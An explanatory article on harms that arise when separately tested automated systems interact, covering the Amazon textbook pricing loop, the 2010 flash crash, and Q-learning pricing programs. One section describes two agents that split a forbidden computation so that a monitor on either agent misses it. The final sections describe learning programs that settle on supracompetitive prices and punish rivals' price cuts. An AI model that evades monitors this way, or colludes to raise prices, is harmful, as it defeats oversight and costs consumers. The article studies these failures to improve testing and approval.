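# Harms that emerge from interactions among separately tested automated systems

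## What testing one system at a time can and cannot show

Automated systems set prices, trade shares and control power equipment. More recently, AI agents (language models that use software tools to pursue a task) have begun to write code and make purchases. Developers usually test each system by itself before deploying it. Once deployed, it interacts with systems that other people built and tested, and one system's output becomes part of another's input. Some failures appear only during these interactions, even though every system behaved acceptably in its own tests.

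A component is one automated system that one party builds, tests and runs. A combined system is several components together with the market, network or workspace through which they affect one another. Component-level approval is a decision to allow a component into use based on tests of that component alone. An interaction harm is one that arises from components reacting to one another and that none of them produces alone.

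### The book about flies

A small, well-recorded example comes from Amazon in April 2011. A researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that there were also two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* puts the other's price at $2,198,177.95. The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were real businesses with thousands of customer ratings each.

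Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

This is a feedback loop: a chain in which one system's output changes another's input and returns to the first. Such a loop can amplify a disturbance or damp it, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes, and which of the two happens depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. Here the loop gain is just the product of the two pricing rules:

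0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

So every round raised both prices by about 27%. Ten rounds multiply them by 1.2684 to the tenth power, which is about 10.78.

The two multipliers explain the whole price rise without any increase in demand. Starting from $2,198,177.95, one round of repricing gives $2,788,233, and on the second day Eisen found both copies at nearly $2.8 million. Two rounds give $3,536,675, and by that evening bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57. Ten rounds give a figure within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93, which the listing reached on 18 April.

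Somebody evidently noticed on 19 April, when the price of profnath's copy dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. The pricing rules stayed in place, however, and the prices rose again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported $976.98 two days later. At one round a day, the price would have risen from $134.97 to only about $562 by then, so either the programs had begun repricing more often or one of the rules had changed. A climb from $134.97 to $2.2 million, the price at which Eisen's laboratory came across the book, would take about 41 daily rounds, which suggests how long the first climb had gone unnoticed.

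### Why each rule made sense

Neither seller answered CNN's questions, so the business reasons are Eisen's guesses, but they are plausible. The first seller, profnath, presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut the other seller slightly, the way a shop charges $9.98 against a rival's $10.00. Eisen suspects that bordeebook charged more because it did not own the book. It had far more good ratings, so some buyers might pay extra for a seller they trusted, and if an order came in, bordeebook could buy profnath's copy and send that on. The markup had to cover the purchase and leave a profit.

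A careful seller might test each program against a rival whose price stays fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and the other rule sets $127.06, and neither price changes after that. The results would be just as sensible at any price at which a textbook has ever sold. Replaying a file of past prices would not help either, because those prices do not respond to the program under test.

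The two pricing rules caused the failure together. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, the loop gain would have been slightly below 1 and the prices would have drifted down. Neither seller could have worked out from its own rule alone whether prices would rise or fall.

One can fairly object to calling these two programs sound, because neither had what Eisen calls a "sanity check" on its output. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software, told CNN that a price ceiling would have prevented the episode and that leaving it out was "a very basic mistake". A ceiling on one program would have been enough. If profnath's program had been capped at $200, bordeebook's price would have settled at about $254. A tester who entered a rival price of one million dollars would also have seen either program produce a price that no bookseller would want to publish.

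Both programs therefore pass a test of ordinary function and fail a test with absurd input. But a missing ceiling does not by itself raise a price, and either program could have run for years without trouble against a rival that stayed at $100. The fly book case is best described as an interaction failure that a simple safeguard in either program would have contained. As far as anyone knows, it did very little damage beyond making a book hard to buy.

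### Safe alone, unsafe together

Safety engineers have long had a name for accidents that come from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, calls them "system accidents". Software engineers call the same problem "feature interaction", in which functions that each work correctly conflict when combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces that literature back to the 1990s. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that a model's scores on benchmarks for safety, bias or robustness describe a component, and that good scores are necessary but do not establish that the deployed system is safe. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent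 Systems*, likewise note that agents that are each safe do not necessarily form a safe group.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that, in a simple mathematical model, agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. They define a sender and a receiver for every whole number. Sender 5 sends the number 5 to its partner and stops. Receiver 5 runs a dangerous program if it receives the number 5, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone on every input, because a sender never runs the dangerous program and a receiver gets no message. Sender 5 is also safe when paired with receiver 8, but when it is paired with receiver 5, the dangerous program runs.

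In the same construction, a regulator could not write a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. Sender 5 and receiver 8 are safe together, as are sender 8 and receiver 5, so all four would have to be on the list. The list would then count sender 5 and receiver 5 as a safe pair, but they are unsafe together.

Only an exact list is impossible, so a regulator could still use a cautious one. Banning every receiver would ensure that no pair of this kind ever runs the dangerous program, but it would also ban many harmless pairs. The receivers are also unusual examples of a sound component, since each contains a dangerous action that runs when triggered, and anyone reading the code would object to it.

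Franco and Gershenson offer a partial reply by constructing two agents that never request the dangerous program, whatever message they receive. The first scrambles an input by doubling it and adding an odd number. The second unscrambles the result and completes the dangerous computation. A monitor on either agent would find only a program that differs from the forbidden one, but together, run in sequence, they compute exactly what the forbidden one computes. Here too, a human reader would probably recognise most of the danger in the second agent. The booksellers' case is harder in this respect because neither pricing rule contains anything bad.

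### Failures that look similar

Many failures in settings with several automated systems are not interaction harms. The simplest come from a defect in one component. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that hospitals used in the 1980s, killed and injured several patients on its own. Kroll and colleagues put much of the blame on overconfidence in the design and on operators and regulators who discounted the reports. They also describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem was different in the MAX-8, and nobody had explained the differences to the pilots. The approval failed because the tests came from another aircraft. Testing the subsystem in the MAX-8 with its pilots could have exposed the problem.

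A shared part can also fail everywhere at once. For about an hour on the evening of 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusted prices automatically for independent sellers on Amazon's British site, offered their goods for as little as a penny. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), one video-games retailer had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. If the tool set prices to a penny in every account, each seller suffered the same defect separately, and a retailer would have lost just as much had it been the tool's only customer. But Smith (2014), in *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell*, describes a self-reinforcing loop that drove the prices down, which would be consistent with copies of the tool undercutting one another. Both may well have contributed. Running a single copy against fixed rival prices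 could test this, because if the price still fell to a penny, the fault would be in the tool.

The last lookalike is a single system that changes its own users' behaviour. A recommender, for example, chooses or ranks what a user is shown. If people come to prefer what it shows them, and it then learns from their clicks, there is a feedback loop and possibly a harm. But the loop has only one automated component, and its operator could discover the effect by watching its own users for long enough. Kroll and colleagues would count the users as components too, which is reasonable for understanding accidents in general. The narrower definition is more useful for judging component-level approval, because it picks out the harms that depend on somebody else's system.

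### Two routes to an interaction harm

The booksellers' programs reacted directly to each other's output, and the harm built up over repeated rounds. Harm can arise this way with only two components, and they can be as different as profnath's rule and bordeebook's.

The other route is correlated behaviour, in which different systems respond in the same way to the same signal, without communicating or needing to notice one another. Harm arises when their simultaneous actions add up to more than the market or network can absorb. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine a market such as household energy, with a few sellers and many AI agents shopping for consumers. When one seller cuts its price slightly, each agent does what its user wants and switches. One switch benefits one household, but when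 nearly every agent switches at once, the seller faces a surge in demand that no individual agent intended or could foresee.

In practice the two routes often combine. In the same example, correlated behaviour becomes a feedback loop between buyers and sellers when the overwhelmed seller raises its price. All the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, that seller raises its price in turn, and the agents move again.

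Correlated behaviour is easy to confuse with a shared part that fails everywhere, because shared parts are usually why systems behave alike. Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input. A tester can distinguish the two by checking whether one copy does its share of the damage when it acts alone. For example, a copy that sells stock for a penny does damage by itself, but a shopping agent that switches supplier to save its user money does not.

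### Was each component acceptable alone, and by what test?

In every case, calling a component acceptable means that it has met a specification, a legal standard, or its owner's expectations in a trial run, under conditions that somebody chose. Kroll and colleagues point out that checking a component against its specification depends on anticipating the situations it will meet. In the booksellers' case, the unstated assumption was that a rival's price did not depend on theirs.

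It will seldom be possible to attribute a harm entirely to one system or entirely to the interactions between systems. Reid and colleagues say that many, though not all, of the failures in their 2026 study start in a single agent and then spread or grow as agents interact. Better testing of that agent would have prevented some of the harm in those cases, so it would be wrong to present them as failures of systems that each worked properly.

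After an accident, someone can nearly always devise a test of one component that would have caught the problem, by feeding in whatever the other component had sent. A fairer standard is whether the owner could have written the test beforehand, without knowing what the other systems would do. A test that checks prices against a ceiling meets that standard, because any bookseller knows roughly what a textbook costs. A test that sends receiver 5 the number 5 does not meet it, unless the tester has read the code or happens to guess the number.

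## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, programs that trade shares and share-index futures took part in a stock market crash. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most of that value came back within half an hour, and the Dow closed 348 points down.

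The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs released joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of the summary, which gives the afternoon's events in Eastern time, some to the second.

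### The market and its traders

A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and the exchange settles it in cash, so no shares change hands. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that afternoon. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, because if the index falls, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

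E-minis trade only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which uses an order book, a list of orders to buy and sell that are waiting for someone to accept them. Traders can add an order to the book at a price they choose, or immediately accept the best order already there. A large sale made this second way uses up the buy orders at the best price, then those at the next price down, and so on. Liquidity, the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, therefore depends on how many orders are waiting near the current price, and traders can cancel those orders at any moment.

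Several other products track the same index. The most important here is SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. If E-minis become cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur can buy E-minis, sell SPY and keep the difference. This pulls the two prices together and connects a large seller of futures with buyers in the share market.

Fundamental traders, such as pension and mutual funds, buy or sell because they want to hold a different position at the end of the day. Intermediaries buy from people who want to sell now and sell to buyers who arrive a little later. They earn a small margin on each contract and hold few at any time. The most active intermediaries are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade fast and often and hold small positions briefly. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash* that no intermediary in the E-mini market had any duty to keep trading.

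### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Investors were uneasy about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

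High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, fundamental buyers and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts that the fund's program sold. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund's program and other sellers. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs who bought E-minis were selling SPY or individual shares at the same time, so SPY also fell by about 3%.

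Too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and the high-frequency traders began passing them quickly among themselves. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those few seconds. By then the buy orders waiting in the book were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

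### How resale speeds up the seller

The fund's program set its selling speed by trading volume, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. But a contract that changes hands six times adds six contracts to volume, even if only one buyer wants to keep it. The program's own sales could therefore raise volume and cause it to sell faster.

Suppose other traders do a steady 10,000 contracts a minute of ordinary trading among themselves, and every contract the program sells goes straight to a buyer who keeps it. Total volume then settles at 10,989 contracts a minute, and the program sells 989 of them, or 9%.

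Now suppose intermediaries start reselling each of the program's contracts five times within the minute. Each contract the program sells then adds six to the volume, so 989 sales add 5,934 and the total rises to 15,934. The program sells 9% of that, or 1,434 contracts, in the next minute and 1,674 in the minute after. Its rate eventually levels off at 1,957 contracts a minute, nearly twice what it was before, even though no new buyers who want to keep the contracts have arrived.

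If intermediaries resell each contract r times, the loop gain is 0.09 × (1 + r), and volume settles at 10,000 divided by (1 − loop gain).

| Resales per contract | Loop gain | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 21,739 | 1,957 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 52,632 | 4,737 |

At slightly more than ten resales the loop gain reaches 1, and the program would keep accelerating until it had nothing left to sell.

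The real market was more complicated, but the regulators described the same mechanism. As volume rose, the program sent orders faster, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. Kyle likewise concludes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the "hot potato" trading sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. However, the final burst of resale can explain little of the fall. It lasted 14 seconds, and the program set its pace by the previous minute's volume, so most of the burst's effect on the program's selling must have come after the fall stopped at 2:45:28.

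### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It is designed to prevent cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. Stop Logic pauses trading when a cascade would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders but could not trade. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

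Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The regulators gave the pause much of the credit for ending the fall. The timing supports them, but this was one event, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices had fallen by 5%. It is clearer that the fund was still selling when the fall ended. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at about 6,700 a minute, while prices were rising. So the return of buyers must have mattered more than the pace of this one seller.

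### The collapse in single shares

At about 2:45 a second crisis began in the share market. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond set limits. Falling futures prices had just pulled share prices down, so many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading. They told regulators that they had worried about faulty data, their losses, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades and leave them with unwanted positions. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew entirely.

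Other firms made the shortage worse. Wholesale dealers usually fill many small investors' orders themselves, but that afternoon many sent most or all of them to the public exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining offers. Falling prices also triggered investors' stop orders. Some shares had no real buyers left, so orders to sell at any price matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that dealers posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny, while others, which had no real sellers left, sold for as much as $100,000.

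Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The firms' automatic stops are an example of correlated behaviour, and of a safeguard that becomes harmful when many systems use it at once. A tester who fed one of these systems a sudden price fall would see it stop trading and would rightly approve. The booksellers' programs lacked this sort of sanity check. The regulators noted that one firm's withdrawal would hardly have affected the market. The harm came from many firms withdrawing together, and no test of a single system could show how many others would stop at the same moment.

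The CME's pause halted buyers and sellers together, so no sale could go through while buyers were absent. A firm that stopped its own system withdrew only its own orders, so everyone else's sell orders could still trade at whatever price remained. The SEC soon began to pilot market-wide pauses in trading of individual shares.

### What the trading records show

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data, which covered every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. The researchers sorted them by how they traded, since traders in this market have no official labels.

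To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. It also had to end those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its daily volume, and keep its position close to that level from minute to minute. The researchers classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May even if they traded differently that day.

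Neither high-frequency traders nor market makers could have absorbed the sale. High-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and market makers' never exceeded 1,500. During the 13 minutes before the pause, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought. A group that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the excess. Arbitrageurs could take on more contracts because they were selling shares at the same time.

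To find out whether intermediaries changed their habits during the fall, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated this equation for each group, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + ε(t)

Here y is the group's total holding of contracts, Δy is the change in that holding during one second, and Δp is the change in price, measured in ticks of 0.25 index points. The β terms describe how the group's trading varies with price changes in the current second and each of the previous 20. A negative δ means that the group tends to return to a small holding, and ε is the part the equation doesn't explain. The researchers then checked whether the coefficients were different during the period from 2:32:00 to 2:45:28 on 6 May.

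On ordinary days, high-frequency traders traded in the direction of price movements, while market makers traded against them. In a second when the price fell by one tick, high-frequency traders together sold about 32 contracts and market makers bought about 14.

During the crash the high-frequency traders' pattern hardly changed. Their estimate for the current second rose from 31.5 to 32.8 contracts per tick, a difference well within statistical error. The market makers' estimate went from −15.5 to about −1.4, so they had nearly stopped buying as the price fell. They now tended to sell about 11 contracts per tick in the following second and buy a few back later. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change in the timing of their response. But the market makers kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause.

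High-frequency traders may have done harm even though they kept to their usual pattern. They normally got rid of contracts quickly, and they did so between 2:41 and 2:44. They also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On the three previous days they made 34% of the hurried sales at the best available price, but 55% of the last hundred before that price dropped. Such trading speeds up a one-tick move in a calm market, but on 6 May the price was falling tick after tick.

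The result for high-frequency traders poses a problem for approving automated systems one at a time. A firm that studied its program on ordinary days would have seen it keep its holdings small and sell when they grew, as intended, and would have predicted quite well how it would trade in the crash. The firm would still have had no warning of the crash itself, because the danger arose when other firms were also trying to sell and few buyers remained.

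Market makers behaved differently under stress, so testing their systems on ordinary days would have been misleading. A firm could have discovered this on its own by running its system on recorded data from a rapid fall in prices, provided that a program rather than a person made the decisions. But the test could not have shown how much the firm's withdrawal from the market would deepen the fall, because recorded prices do not respond to new trading decisions.

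The finding that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded is weaker than it may sound. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the statistical error is large enough to hide a change of perhaps 14 contracts per tick in either direction. The ordinary-day equation explains only about 2% of the second-by-second variation in the group's holdings. The data also cover only completed trades, so they would not show a firm cancelling buy orders waiting in the book. This study and the regulators' report do not independently confirm each other, because the report drew on an early version of the study and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

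### Competing explanations

Euromoney's *Circular trading* reported that the regulators' account did not convince everyone involved in trading. Nobody outside the firms has the specifications of all the programs that were running, so nobody can simulate the afternoon's trading with one of them removed. Most rival explanations concern why the buyers disappeared.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown of arbitrage. Arbitrage normally lets a large seller of E-minis indirectly reach buyers in other markets. If it fails, only buyers in the E-mini market remain, and the same sale has a much larger effect. Their evidence is that the prices of the E-mini and SPY, which track the same index, drifted apart shortly before they collapsed. Menkveld's *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* reports a similar pattern in the 31 S&P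 500 shares that crashed most heavily, with prices for the same share drifting apart across trading venues shortly before the collapse.

The fund was also a victim. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's article for INSEAD Knowledge, puts the extra cost to the fund at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2% to 6% of the value of the sale. Most of its selling came after the breakdown, when the E-mini was recovering more slowly than SPY. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis at more than 1% below the price that buyers were bidding for SPY. Although prices rose while the program sold faster than ever, E-mini prices probably rose less than they would have without it.

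Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Prices on different venues also disagree when they are all moving very fast, so the crash itself could have caused some of the gaps. Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were still buying E-minis and selling shares or SPY in the last minutes before the pause, which suggests that arbitrage had weakened but not stopped. If the explanation is correct, the crash was more of an interaction failure, because the fund could not have learned by testing its own program that the link to other markets was about to weaken.

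Intermediaries fear trading with people who know more than they do, because an intermediary who keeps buying from better-informed sellers will lose money. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) measured this kind of order flow, called "toxic", by dividing trading into batches of equal volume and averaging how one-sided the batches were. A batch of 1,000 contracts with 700 sales and 300 purchases, for example, has an imbalance of 0.4. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Easley et al. found abnormally high toxicity in the hours before the crash, which would help to explain why so many buy orders had disappeared by 2:30.

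A measure of imbalance cannot distinguish informed selling from other selling. The fund was hedging, and the quick recovery suggests that the sellers as a group had no special knowledge. But intermediaries could not have known that at the time, so it was reasonable for each of them to become cautious. Toxicity may therefore explain why the market was fragile, but not what set off the fall.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected that the fund's program had never sent an order that would trade immediately. If all its orders waited in the book until a buyer came along, the program was not forcing the price down as the regulators' account implies. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trading and found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. This seems to refute Nanex's claim that the program sent no such orders. The other half were limit orders,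 some of which may have waited for buyers, so the objection may still apply to part of the sale.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. A large false sell order leads other traders and their programs to trade as if the price were about to fall. The CFTC alleged that he kept sell orders worth nearly $200 million in the order book for more than two hours before the steep drop.

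Sarao's orders may well have added to the pressure on a weak market, but they cannot be a sufficient explanation for the crash, because he had used similar methods on many other days without causing one. To the extent that his orders did contribute, the crash was less a case of sound components failing together, because a program built to place false orders is unacceptable by itself. Anyone who inspected it could have objected without knowing what other traders' programs would do.

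### Was the sale simply badly programmed?

A simpler view is that the fund used a bad program. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, calls it an "unsophisticated volume-driven algorithm", and there are good reasons for this criticism. The fund had made a sale of this size once before, within the previous year, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

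The weakness was also foreseeable. A test with made-up data, in which the price fell by 5% while volume rose tenfold, would have shown the program selling ten times faster at worse and worse prices. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) describes a precedent from three days after the crash of October 1987, when large sell orders hit the S&P futures market at the opening and the price dropped by about 20%, then recovered within minutes. A test based on that morning would not have required knowing what other firms' programs would do in 2010. By this standard, the sell program was not sound even on its own, at least for an order of this size in a volatile market.

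Trading at a fixed share of volume was one of the usual ways to carry out a large order, and it looks reasonable on an ordinary day. Volume on the three previous days averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At 9% of that, or about 530 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. The fund was selling to protect itself against a falling market, so a price limit that stopped the program when prices fell would have left the fund unprotected when it most needed the hedge.

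The size of the fund's sale does not explain the size of the fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva use a formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders in individual American shares, to predict how far a sale will move prices given its size and the market's usual volume and volatility. The formula predicts a drop of 0.61% for the fund's sale, but the actual drop was 5.12%. It leaves out the speed of the sale and the fragility of the market, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed may have magnified the effect. The sale was fast partly because of the design of the fund's selling program and partly because of the volume that other traders' programs were generating.

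The objection is about half right. The program had a defect that its owner could have found, and a price limit or a minimum duration would probably have made the fall in the futures market much smaller. But the defect became dangerous because rapid resale inflated the volume and intermediaries could take on few more contracts. The objection is even weaker for the collapse in single shares, which the fund's program was not trading. The firms' systems stopped trading those shares because prices had fallen sharply, and they would presumably have done the same after a sharp fall with any other cause.

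## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, and the $23 million textbook price they produced was obviously wrong. Other pricing programs learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. Two such programs selling against each other can end up charging perhaps a fifth more than competing sellers would, an increase few customers would notice. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works.

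### Why rivals might not undercut each other

Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply, in any currency. Each seller charges either 1.47 or 1.93. The table shows their profits per potential customer, which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculated in *Artificial Collusion* from a standard model of demand.

| | B charges 1.47 | B charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
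| A charges 1.47 | A 0.2229, B 0.2229 | A 0.3679, B 0.1180 |
| A charges 1.93 | A 0.1180, B 0.3679 | A 0.3375, B 0.3375 |

If the sellers compete only once, A earns more with the lower price whatever B charges. It earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 if B's price is high, and 0.2229 instead of 0.1180 if B's price is low. The same is true for B, so both charge 1.47 and earn less than they would have at 1.93.

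The competitive price, which economists also call the Nash price, is 1.47 here. At that price, neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. It is well above cost because the products differ a little, so a seller can charge more than cost without losing all its customers. The monopoly price, 1.93, maximises the two sellers' combined profit. A supracompetitive price is any price that sellers hold above the competitive one.

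When sellers set prices repeatedly, cutting a price can reduce a seller's total profit. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.93, and each follows the rule of charging 1.47 if their prices differed in the last round and 1.93 otherwise. If A cuts its price once, it earns an extra 0.0304 in that round. In the next round both sellers charge 1.47, and A earns 0.1146 less than it would have without the cut. After that, prices return to 1.93.

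Whether the cut is profitable depends on A's discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. The cut loses money if δ × 0.1146 is more than 0.0304, or when δ is above about 0.27. At an annual interest rate of 3.7%, a seller that changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999, so a single round of low prices is far more than enough to deter a cut.

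Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message. People find this difficult because they have to settle on the same high price and the same response to a price cut without discussing either. Older laboratory experiments found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four, although some newer ones found more of it. Partly because it is difficult for people, competition law has mostly focused on explicit agreements.

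### How a program learns a price

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. In these studies the action is a price, and the situation is usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round. After each round the program updates one estimate, the one for the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

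Here s is the old situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the situation that followed. The last term is the highest estimate for any price in the new situation. The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the new experience gets.

Take the two-price market with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Both sellers charged 1.93 in the last round. The program's estimate for charging 1.93 again is 6.75, which is what a profit of 0.3375 in every future round is worth. Its estimate for cutting to 1.47 is 6.80, so it cuts, and earns 0.3679. Suppose the rival now tends to answer cuts with a low price, and the program's best estimate in the new situation is therefore only 6.64. The update is

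0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × (0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.64) ≈ 6.781

The estimate for cutting has fallen, even though the cut earned more in that round than the high price would have. If nothing else changes, three more such updates will take the estimate below 6.75, and the program will stop cutting. The program learns the cost of retaliation through its estimate for the next situation, although nobody has programmed it to expect retaliation.

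The program explores, meaning it sometimes picks a price at random, because it would never learn about the other prices if it always chose the one with the highest estimate. In most of these studies, it picks at random every time at first and then less and less often.

### Two learners in one market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market with the demand model behind the table above. Each program could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It observed its own profit and both programs' last prices, and could not communicate with the other. It had to estimate 3,375 values, one for each combination of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and the 15 prices it could choose next.

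A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. For example, if two sellers earn 0.32 each, their profit gain is (0.32 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 85%.

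Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the combination that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is still high compared with the older experiments with people.

High prices could mean only that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues tested this by removing the conditions that retaliation depends on. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse list of prices.

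They also tested for retaliation directly. Once a pair's prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs price as they had learned to. The other program usually cut its price in the next round, and prices typically returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The program that made the forced cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

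After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next round before prices recovered. This is good evidence that prices were not merely drifting back to a resting point, because then they would have risen without falling further first.

Calvano's programs set their prices at the same time, which real sellers seldom do. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning programs take turns instead. They sold identical products, so the cheaper seller got every customer, and each program saw only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended at a price above the competitive level that neither program could profit by changing. In 241 of those runs, it was the price that maximised joint profit. When one program was forced to cut its price in those 241 runs, a short price war followed, and that program lost more from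 the war than it gained from the cut.

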